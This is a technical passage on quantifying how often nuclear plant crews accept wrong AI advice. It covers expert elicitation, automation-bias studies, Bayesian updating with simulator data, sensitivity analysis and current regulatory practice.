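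It is unclear how often this happens on nuclear panels. The NRC gives advice on managing social pressure, but its 2024 guidance lists the technical basis for social biases as future work.

After discussion in the Australian study, seven of the nine experts' best estimates for the seed questions moved closer to the truth, and the other two moved only slightly further away. The organisers used the IDEA procedure, in which experts give private estimates before and after discussion, and a facilitator asked the experts to consider the full range of opinions and the reasons for each. The study cannot show which of these precautions mattered. The organisers also found strong personalities harder to manage in a workshop than in their earlier remote elicitations.

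Written reasons can help an analyst tell whether experts changed their estimates because they were persuaded or because they felt pressured. Suppose five people lower f after the supervisor describes how crews handled misleading gauges in training. If the description persuaded them, their reasons should mention those sessions. If their reasons stay the same and only their estimates change, the analyst should suspect pressure and report both sets of estimates.

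### Vendors, sceptics and conflicts of interest

A developer benefits from a low w, while a researcher who has spent years warning about automation could lose credibility if w turns out to be low. Both can favour the evidence that suits them without being dishonest. A panel that includes both may still be biased, because their biases need not cancel.

Suppose the developer's engineer estimates w at 0.002 and the sceptic estimates it at 0.2. The choice of average determines how much each expert can change the result by exaggerating. If the engineer lowers the estimate to 0.0005, the arithmetic average barely changes but the geometric average halves. If the sceptic instead raises the 0.2 estimate to 0.4, the arithmetic average nearly doubles.

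Publishing members' interests helps readers see where to look for bias but doesn't remove it. Scoring predictions goes further because it gives experts a reason not to slant their answers. Stillwell and colleagues describe the Brier score, which counts towards weather forecasters' promotion. For each event the score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a lower score is better.

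Suppose an operator privately thinks a crew has a 30% chance of following wrong advice but says 10%, because the plant has already bought the system. The operator's expected score is:

- Honest answer: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- Slanted answer: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25

Reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, but the penalty for misreporting is small when events are rare. An engineer who believes w is 5% but reports 1% scores only 0.0016 worse per test run on average, which is too little to notice without thousands of runs. Asking for a range for the number of errors in the next 500 runs would be better, because the 25 errors the engineer expects are clearly different from a claim of 5.

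The forecasters' good calibration suggests that scoring works, but they also practise every day and soon learn whether they were right. Experts on a panel that meets for three days are scored too, but they don't get that practice.

### Experts who have read the same studies

If two experts rely on the same experiment and it is misleading, both will be wrong in the same direction. With n experts and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel's average is about as informative as this number of independent experts:

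n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ = 0.5, six experts provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Twenty provide as much as 1.9, and no panel, however large, provides as much as 2. We don't know ρ for a panel estimating f, but it could easily be high because the evidence comes from a few studies. Participants in those studies often received wrong advice, which may have made them warier than operators would be of a system that rarely fails. If so, every expert who relies on those studies will underestimate f.

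Mixing professions should reduce the correlation. An earlier review that Stillwell and colleagues cite concluded that the more group members' opinions differ, the more the group's judgement improves on individuals' judgements. They caution that a poorly informed member can also pull the group's answer away from the truth.

The analyst can check whether the experts rely on the same evidence by asking each of them which study influenced them most and what they would estimate without it. If most of the panel name the mammography experiment and would lower f from 0.3 to 0.15 without it, their agreement depends largely on a single study of 27 radiologists.

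### Tests of expert HEPs

In the early 1980s, the NRC began to examine whether experts could estimate human error probabilities (HEPs). A 1982 review by Stillwell and colleagues found that experts in other fields had a mixed record. Bankers and stock analysts often did no better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, though stock prices are close to unpredictable. Nurses and nursing students accurately estimated how familiar quantities, such as birth weight and blood pressure, vary in the population. In one study, doctors' estimated probabilities of a skull fracture had a correlation of 0.88 with the patients' actual diagnoses.

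The NRC then turned to HEPs themselves. *Procedures for using expert judgment to estimate human-error probabilities* (1983) compared ways of obtaining them. *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984) tested two of these on tasks at boiling water reactors: paired comparisons, in which experts say which of two errors is more likely, and direct estimation, in which they write down a probability. The test produced HEPs for 35 tasks, which would take 595 comparisons if an expert judged every pair. Comer and colleagues concluded that HRA should give such techniques "strong consideration".

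A shorter paper on the same test, *Evaluation of the use of expert judgment to estimate human error probabilities*, lists the test's criteria as practicality, acceptability and usefulness. Those are good reasons to adopt a procedure, but a panel that finds it practical and acceptable could still give HEPs that are ten times too low.

Experts' estimates can also correlate strongly with the true HEPs and still be inaccurate. If an expert makes every HEP exactly ten times too low, the correlation is perfect. In the simulator comparisons of 2007 to 2011, analysts ranked actions better than they estimated HEPs, which is a milder version of this problem, though the results reflect the HRA methods as well as the analysts' judgement.

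Experts who judge a whole event at once, without rating separate factors, also tend to disagree with each other. Boring attributes much of this to their freedom to choose what to focus on. One analyst may concentrate on plant conditions and another on how the failure fits into the PSA model.

An expert panel estimating f will therefore probably rank situations more reliably than it estimates the probability in each. It may correctly judge that crews follow wrong advice more often when a faulty gauge supports it, yet be far off on both probabilities. Even one measured value of f would help correct the overall level of the estimates.

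### Experience with last year's model

An engineer who has maintained pumps for 20 years can apply most of that experience to next year's pumps, but experience with AI goes out of date much faster. Someone who spent months correcting a model's mistakes may expect its successor to make them too, while someone who has watched each version improve may assume that every kind of error is becoming rarer. An update could fix the errors they remember and introduce a new one.

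Operators' experience also becomes outdated. If instructors base f on a crew that learned to distrust an old version, their estimate will be too low for new operators who have only seen the system succeed.

Analysts in the Australian study had no national loss record for the aircraft, so they started from other countries' losses and asked experts to adjust for differences in weather, communications and aircrew experience. The same method could let analysts use an earlier AI system's record without assuming that nothing has changed. They might ask experts, "Version 4 gave wrong advice in 40 of 1,000 simulator runs. In how many of the same runs will version 5 do so?"

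This question anchors experts on 40, so they should first list what the developer has changed and which errors each change might affect. The question is useful because the plant can soon check the answer. If an expert says 5 to 15 and the new version is wrong in 60 runs, the analyst has evidence about both the software's reliability and the expert's judgment.

### What pilots said and what they did

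Operators' own estimates of f are likely to be unreliable because people are poor judges of how much they rely on automation. The best-known example is *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a study in which airline pilots used to computerised cockpits flew a simulator. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that the displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show an engine fire.

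During the flight, the alerting system gave a false fire warning, and "virtually all" the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

According to Stein, the pilots said this before the flight, but Aviation Today reports that they completed the questionnaire afterwards. So the pilots did not break a promise, and some may have written down the textbook rule because they realised they had not followed it. The result is still alarming for elicitation. If a panel of these pilots had been asked what a competent crew does when one alert contradicts every other indication, their answers would have implied an f near zero, but the value in the simulator was close to 1.

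An experiment with 40 students suggests that trust ratings can mislead in the same way. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how the students used an automated aid on a simplified flight task. They knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid was not. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, but the students estimated about 82% on average. Although they underestimated its accuracy, they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, which gives an f of 0.65.

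The ratings carried some information, because students who thought the aid erred more often tended to follow fewer wrong directives (a correlation of −0.44). A trust questionnaire may therefore help identify which operators rely on a system most, but it cannot supply a value for f.

Experts may also put too much faith in rules. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of training:

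| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Implied f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 | 0.64 |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 | 0.55 |
| They must check, and people tend to over-rely on such aids | 2.59 | 0.43 |

The explanation of automation bias made a statistically significant difference, but the order to check, the on-screen "Verify" prompt and the second crew member did not. If a panel member puts f at 0.02 because the plant's procedures require crews to check all advice, they are assuming an effect that the students did not show. Licensed operators have far more training in following procedures than the students, so their f could still be well below 0.43.

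A plant could measure this bias directly by asking operators, before a training session, to predict how many of 20 crews will follow a wrong recommendation. Instructors would then give the crews one without warning. If the operators predict 2 and the result is 8, the 95% interval for f is 0.19 to 0.64, which excludes their prediction of 0.1. The panel would then know roughly how much operators underestimate f.

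### Language models as simulated crews

Some HRA researchers now use language models to imitate operators, which avoids asking people to predict their own behaviour. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated control room in which three copies of one model play crew members of high, medium and low rank. Each copy's written role describes its knowledge, responsibilities and typical behaviour under stress, including how readily it defers to authority. The software announces plant events from a fixed timeline, and the copies discuss them. A separate agent then reads the conversation and calculates measures such as the crew's decision time and how often members held back concerns.

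Xiao and colleagues compared the simulation with the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Its pass rates for face validity (whether the behaviour looks realistic) were 43.5% and 52.6%. For Three Mile Island, the simulated decision delay was 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident.

That close match is weaker evidence than it appears. The simulation lasts only about 150 minutes, so the delay could not have been much longer. It was also unlikely to be much shorter, because a moderator agent checks for behaviour such as a "historically implausible recovery" and sends hidden corrections to the agent responsible. If a simulated crew began to solve the problem after 20 minutes, the moderator might steer it back towards the historical mistake.

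The agents also play real people from two of the industry's most thoroughly documented accidents, and the model's training data probably include many accounts of both. Because both crews failed, the comparison cannot show whether the simulation would let a crew succeed when a real one would. A human error probability (HEP) depends on how often crews succeed and how often they fail. Neither accident involved AI advice, so the results cannot be used to estimate f.

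Even with better validation, running such a simulation many times would not be equivalent to asking many experts. If 250 of 1,000 simulated crews follow a wrong recommendation, the 95% interval is 0.22 to 0.28, but that interval describes only how often this model follows the advice when given these role descriptions. If the true f for licensed crews is 0.6, another 10,000 runs will narrow the interval around a value that is too low.

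The formula for dependent experts gives the same result. Runs of one model share its training and therefore most of its errors about people, so ρ is close to 1 and the whole set provides little more information than one expert. Using models from several companies should help somewhat, but developers train them on much of the same text. If the advisory system also uses a language model, a simulated crew that runs on the same model may accept the wrong advice for the same reason that the system gave it, which would make f too high.

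A fair test would use results that were not available to any model, such as the NRC's unpublished counts from its student experiments. Researchers could give simulated students the same steps and compare their acceptance rates with the real students' rates on each task. A model that predicted these rates well could join a panel as a single expert, with the same weight however many times it was run.

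## Updating the estimates and using them in a safety decision

When a plant later tests crews in a simulator, the analyst can use the results to update the panel's estimate of wrong-advice acceptance, f. The update uses the same Bayesian rule that PSA analysts already use for pumps and valves.

### Adding simulator results to a panel's estimate

Suppose the panel's combined estimate of f has a mean of 0.25 and a 90% range of about 0.05 to 0.52. A Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 6, written Beta(2,6), matches this. Beta distributions cover values from 0 to 1, and the mean of Beta(α,β) is α/(α + β). Groth, Smith and colleagues explain in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities* that α can be thought of as a number of failures and α + β as the number of demands that produced them. The panel's judgement therefore has the same weight as a test in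 which two of eight crews followed wrong advice.

To update the distribution, the analyst adds the new failures to α and the new successes to β. If 3 of 20 simulator crews follow wrong advice, Beta(2,6) becomes Beta(2 + 3, 6 + 17), or Beta(5,23). The mean falls to 5/28, or about 0.18, and the 90% range narrows to 0.08–0.31.

The analyst then puts the mean into the earlier formula for AI-assisted failure:

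P(fail) = w·f + w(1 − f)·h + (1 − w)·r·h

Here the AI error probability (w) is 0.05, the unaided HEP (h) is 0.01 and correct-advice rejection (r) is 0.1.

| Value of f | HEP with AI |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 (panel only) | 0.014 |
| 0.18 (panel and 20 crews) | 0.010 |
| 1 (every crew follows wrong advice) | 0.051 |

Without AI the HEP is 0.010, so the AI system, which looked harmful before the new data, now appears to make almost no difference. The break-even value of f is 0.173, just below the updated mean of 0.179. There is about a 51% chance that the true f is below the break-even value, in which case the AI helps.

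With a result this close, the panel's confidence in its estimate matters. The table compares three panels that all give a mean of 0.25 but differ in confidence.

| Panel's distribution | Equivalent number of crews | Mean f if 3 of 20 crews follow | HEP with AI | Mean f if 10 of 20 follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(0.5,1.5) | 2 | 0.16 | 0.0093 | 0.48 |
| Beta(2,6) | 8 | 0.18 | 0.0103 | 0.43 |
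| Beta(20,60) | 80 | 0.23 | 0.0128 | 0.30 |

After the same 3 of 20 result, the AI looks slightly useful under the least confident panel's estimate and harmful under the most confident panel's. The last column shows the problem with overconfidence. If half the crews follow wrong advice, the most confident panel's estimate rises only to 0.30.

The analyst should also check whether the data are surprising. Beta(2,6) implies a chance of just under 5% that 12 or more of 20 crews would follow the advice. If 12 did, the rule would give a mean of 0.5, but it would be better to find out first what the panel had missed.

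Groth and colleagues applied this method to SPAR-H, using the four American crews from the simulator comparisons of 2007 to 2011. They treated each SPAR-H value as equivalent to half a failure, and chose the number of demands so that the mean equaled that value. One scenario was a total loss of feedwater, in which crews had 45 minutes to start feed and bleed. SPAR-H gave an HEP of 0.001, and all four crews succeeded, which lowered it only to 0.00099. In a harder scenario with a ruptured steam generator tube, SPAR-H gave 0.167. One of the four crews failed, which raised the HEP to 0.21. When they also counted crews that took longer than 40 minutes as failures, three of the four had failed and the HEP rose to 0.50.

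Groth and colleagues suggest that data consistent with SPAR-H make the method more credible. The feed-and-bleed result is weak support, since there would be an 81% chance of all four crews succeeding even if the HEP were 0.05. In the harder scenario, the result depends heavily on how failure is defined.

### When the panel disagrees

A single Beta distribution cannot represent a panel with two opposing views. Suppose half the experts think f is about 0.05 and the other half think it is about 0.5. The analyst can give each view its own distribution, such as Beta(2,38) and Beta(5,5), and a weight of 50%, then use Bayes' theorem to update both the weights and the distributions. If 3 of 20 crews follow wrong advice, the lower view's weight rises to 76% and the overall mean falls from 0.275 to 0.13. The data partly resolve the disagreement in favour of the lower view, which the analysis would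 not have shown if the experts had agreed on a compromise figure beforehand.

Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2023), in *A Bayesian two-stage approach to integrate simulator data and expert judgment*, go further by modelling how the HEP varies instead of assuming one value for everyone. Their model combines experts' estimates with simulator results to produce an HEP and a distribution for its variability. They checked it on artificial data, applied it to human failure events from the literature and examined how biased expert estimates would affect the results. *Bayesian modeling of expert elicitation in human reliability analysis* (2025), published in the Journal of Risk and Reliability, develops the theory and a model for expert judgement where data on human error are scarce.

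Variability between plants matters for f too. If one plant's crews almost always check the advice and another's seldom do, an average over both plants will not be accurate for either.

### Discounting data from students and other industries

The analyst may also have results from people who are not licensed operators. Counting them in full would let a large study of doctors overwhelm a small one of reactor crews. A common solution is the power prior, which gives each borrowed observation a weight λ between 0 and 1. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the rule for a Beta distribution:

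- New α = old α + failures in the target group + λ × borrowed failures
- New β = old β + successes in the target group + λ × borrowed successes

In the Swedish ECG records, physicians left 36 of the software's 89 errors uncorrected. Suppose the organisers kept this study out of the panel's briefing, so adding it now does not count it twice. With λ = 0.1, the 36 uncorrected errors count as 3.6 failures and the 53 corrected ones as 5.3 successes. Adding these to Beta(5,23) gives Beta(8.6,28.3).

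| Weight on the Swedish records (λ) | Mean f | HEP with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.019 |

No formula can determine how much a Swedish physician resembles a reactor crew. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) reviews methods that set λ from the data, giving a low weight when the two groups' results conflict. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a weight that reaches 1 when the two sets of data are fully compatible. But 20 crews are too few to test compatibility well. The 95% interval for 3 of 20 runs from 0.03 to 0.38, which narrowly excludes the Swedish rate of 0.40, but would have included it if one more crew had followed the advice. Because it would be easy to pick the weight that gives the preferred conclusion,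 the analyst should choose λ before seeing the crews' results and report the answer for several values.

Data from students also need a correction for repeated answers. In Skitka's first experiment, 40 students each received six wrong directives and together followed about 157 of the 240. If the correlation between one student's answers is 0.5, the 240 answers carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. With λ = 0.1, they then count as about seven crews and raise the mean f from 0.18 to 0.27, compared with 0.40 without the correction.

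Discounting reduces the influence of borrowed data but doesn't correct their bias. If students trust automation more than operators do, a smaller weight leaves a smaller error in the same direction. Analysts can instead mix two distributions, one that uses the borrowed data and one that doesn't, and let the new results change their weights. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes a version in which the second distribution is deliberately vague. The calculation is the same as for the divided panel, so borrowed data that fit the crews' results badly lose most of their weight.

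Analysts can also use the power prior for w. Suppose version 4 of the software was wrong in 40 of 1,000 simulator runs, and version 5 was wrong in 1 of its first 100. Pooling all the runs gives w = 0.037, and ignoring the old version gives 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the estimate is (4 + 1) / (100 + 100), or 0.025. The weight λ should be lower if the developer retrained the model than if they changed only the display.

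### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes the inputs to see which affect the answer. This table shows the effect of varying one input at a time while keeping the others at w = 0.05, f = 0.18, h = 0.01 and r = 0.1. The range for f is the updated 90% range, and the other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Range | HEP with AI | HEP without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
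| w | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 0.010 |
| f | 0.08 to 0.31 | 0.005 to 0.017 | 0.010 |
| r | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.010 to 0.014 | 0.010 |
| h | 0.003 to 0.03 | 0.009 to 0.013 | 0.003 to 0.03 |

The HEP without AI, h, can decide whether the plant should install the system, even though it affects the HEP with AI less than any other parameter does. The AI triples the number of failures if h is 0.003 but prevents more than half of them if h is 0.03. A sensitivity analysis for an installation decision should therefore compare the HEPs with and without AI.

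Changing one input at a time also misses the effects of combinations. In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) varied all the inputs together, then fixed one at a time and measured how much the distribution of the HEP changed. They used a simplified model similar to IDHEAS-ECA and 21 rows of artificial data, with few or no entries for some of the harsher conditions. In their three example cases, the 95th percentile of the HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They estimate that this ratio could reach 5 to 10 where fewer than three data entries support an important condition.

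When only f is uncertain, the ratio for this section's AI-assisted HEP is about 7 before the simulator test and 3 after it. Radziszewski and Sakurahara assumed no weight could exceed 5, but IDHEAS-ECA has a weight of 30, so their ratios may be too low for conditions without data.

### Finding the measurement most worth making

A measurement is worth making only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the plant has the panel's Beta(2,6) distribution but no crew data yet, and will install the AI if it lowers the expected HEP. The panel's mean gives an HEP of 0.014 with the AI, compared with 0.010 without it, so the plant would reject the AI.

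However, there is a 35% chance that f is below the break-even value of 0.173. If the plant knew f exactly, it would install the system when f was below that value and reject it otherwise. Averaged over the possible values of f, this would lower the expected HEP by 0.0012. The table gives the same calculation for each input, with the others at their means.

| Input learned exactly | What the analyst believes beforehand | Expected reduction in HEP |
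| --- | --- | --- |
| h | 80% chance of 0.005, 20% chance of 0.03 | 0.0027 |
| w | Beta(2,38): mean 0.05, 90% range 0.01 to 0.12 | 0.0015 |
| f | Beta(2,6): mean 0.25, 90% range 0.05 to 0.52 | 0.0012 |
| r | Mean 0.1, any range | 0 |

Measuring r has no value for this decision because, even if crews never rejected correct advice, wrong advice would cause failures on 1.25% of demands, which is more than the crews' unaided rate. Measuring h is the most valuable here, although that result depends on the invented beliefs about h. The value of measuring h is another reason to include a no-advice condition in any simulator experiment.

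Under the panel's distribution, a test with 20 crews would lower the expected HEP by about 0.0008, two-thirds of the reduction from knowing f exactly. The plant would install the system only if two or fewer crews followed the wrong advice, and the chance of that is 27%. In the earlier example, three of the 20 crews followed it, so the plant would not install the system. The plant should probably test the software first, because learning w is worth slightly more than learning f and running software on a simulator takes less of operators' time.

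### The case for using elicited values

Groth and colleagues make the strongest argument for putting expert estimates into a PSA. They point out that no single source provides objective error frequencies, so an analyst who insists on them throws away relevant information. PSAs already combine judgement and data for hardware. Decision-makers also learn more from a wide distribution for f than from no estimate.

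Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for using expert estimates in a safety decision. The NRC says it based its choice of break size, in a proposed revision of its emergency core cooling rules, on the expert panel's pipe-break frequencies. But AI advisers have almost no service history, whereas reactor pipes had been in use for decades.

The main objection is that even a wide distribution can give little probability to the true value. Beta(2,6) gives f only a 0.4% chance of exceeding 0.7, yet the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had an f of about 0.75. An analyst who uses an elicited distribution should therefore also show the result for values of f that are very unlikely under it.

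NUREG-2255, the NRC's 2024 guidance on elicitation, gives a related warning to NRC staff who conduct licensing reviews of systems such as reactor protection. It says that "judgment should not be used as a substitute for inadequate evidence" and that staff should ask the applicant for more information instead. The warning is about reviewers filling gaps in an application, so it doesn't forbid elicited inputs in a PSA. But an applicant that could test 20 crews and submits a panel's opinion instead should expect to be asked for more information.

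### The case for using only bounding values

A bounding value is one that the true value cannot plausibly exceed. With f = 1, the analyst doesn't have to defend an estimate of how crews behave. In the feedwater example, the operators have to act about twice in 100,000 years, so an HEP of 0.051 gives about one accident in a million years. If that frequency is acceptable for the plant, the analyst can stop there without using a panel.

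Bounding works less well for deciding whether to install the system. If w is 0.01, setting f to 1 gives an HEP of 0.011, slightly worse than with no AI. With f = 0.18, the same system would cut the HEP to 0.003. Rejecting the system on the cautious assumption would deprive the crew of advice that could prevent most of its failures. An extreme value for one action in a PSA can also make that action look like the plant's biggest problem and draw attention away from others that matter more.

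Bounding f does not remove the need for judgement either. The result of 0.051 is an upper bound only if w is no higher than 0.05, and showing that at 95% confidence takes at least 59 representative test demands without a failure. If w and f are both 1, the HEP is 1. The NRC lists doubt about whether bounding assumptions are reasonable among the circumstances that can justify an elicitation.

### The case for giving AI no credit

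Bye describes arrangements in which the safety claim relies on traditional systems and not on the AI, so a plant might use AI safely even if the AI itself isn't safe. This requires confinement, which strictly limits what the AI can receive and affect, and protection against the consequences if the AI fails.

This approach can make f almost irrelevant. Suppose a conventional interlock stops operators from shutting off the injection pumps while the reactor still needs water, and it fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. Even if every crew follows the wrong advice, the HEP with AI is about 0.0015 instead of 0.051. This assumes that the interlock doesn't use the same faulty gauge as the software, and that a crew it has blocked then does as well as a crew without advice. The plant would also have to show that the interlock won't prevent crews from stopping the pumps when they should, and an interlock does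 little to prevent errors of omission.

Without such a barrier, "no credit" can be misleading. If the analyst leaves the AI out of the PSA, the calculation ignores the harm from wrong advice as well as the benefit of correct advice. A version that keeps the harm would be:

P(fail) = w·f + (1 − w·f)·h

With w = 0.05 and f = 0.18, this gives 0.019, almost twice the unaided HEP. So the analyst still needs to estimate or bound f unless something other than the operator can stop the wrong action.

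### When human-AI safety needs analysis

Bye argues that analysts should ask when they need to analyse the safety of people working with AI before they ask how to do it. This depends on whether the AI is inside the control loop, the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time. Human operators are part of that loop, so an AI that advises them is too. Software that helps engineers search old event reports is outside the loop, but it becomes part of the loop if the plant connects it to a system that advises operators during an event.

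For AI inside the control loop, Bye would keep the usual questions of risk analysis: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For a simple AI controller that regulates the level in a tank, confinement and testing can be used to determine what can go wrong and how likely it is, and backup safety systems deal with the consequences. Bye concludes that AI should not operate in the control loop without human oversight. This makes f more important, because f measures how often the oversight fails.

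CNSC, ONR and NRC classify AI uses by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the AI has. They also consider whether people can verify the output in a reasonable time before anyone acts on it. If a crew has five minutes to judge a recommendation, it formally makes the decision but may have little more chance to verify the output than if the AI were acting alone. The three regulators add that they make no claim in their classification about how to quantify the risk.

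### Current regulatory practice

So far, regulators favour independent protection over a numerical case for the AI. CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends entirely on a single layer. They expect some uses of AI to be very hard to justify because a failure would be serious. Others, such as a robot that spares workers a radiation dose, may be tolerable if the safety benefit clearly outweighs the risk.

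An international exercise reached similar conclusions about an AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through a mock safety case over two workshops. They wanted diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models. They considered an explainable AI insufficient on its own for uses with serious consequences. They also recommended forming a group to write guidance on subjects such as uncertainty standards and validation.

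In Britain, ONR (2026) brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations to work through four industry examples. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will make any licensing decisions.

The NRC considers its framework generally sufficient for AI, but a Southwest Research Institute study for the agency found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides, according to a summary in Nuclear Engineering International. Some gaps concern testing before operation, and others concern training and whether AI systems need a switch that returns control to operators. The institute also wants AI systems to detect when their input differs greatly from their training data, which could warn a crew about the situations in which w is highest.

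A plant that submits an elicited f would still have little guidance on how much weight it will carry. The NRC's NUREG-2255 explains how to obtain experts' judgement, but how to weigh that judgement against other evidence is outside its scope.
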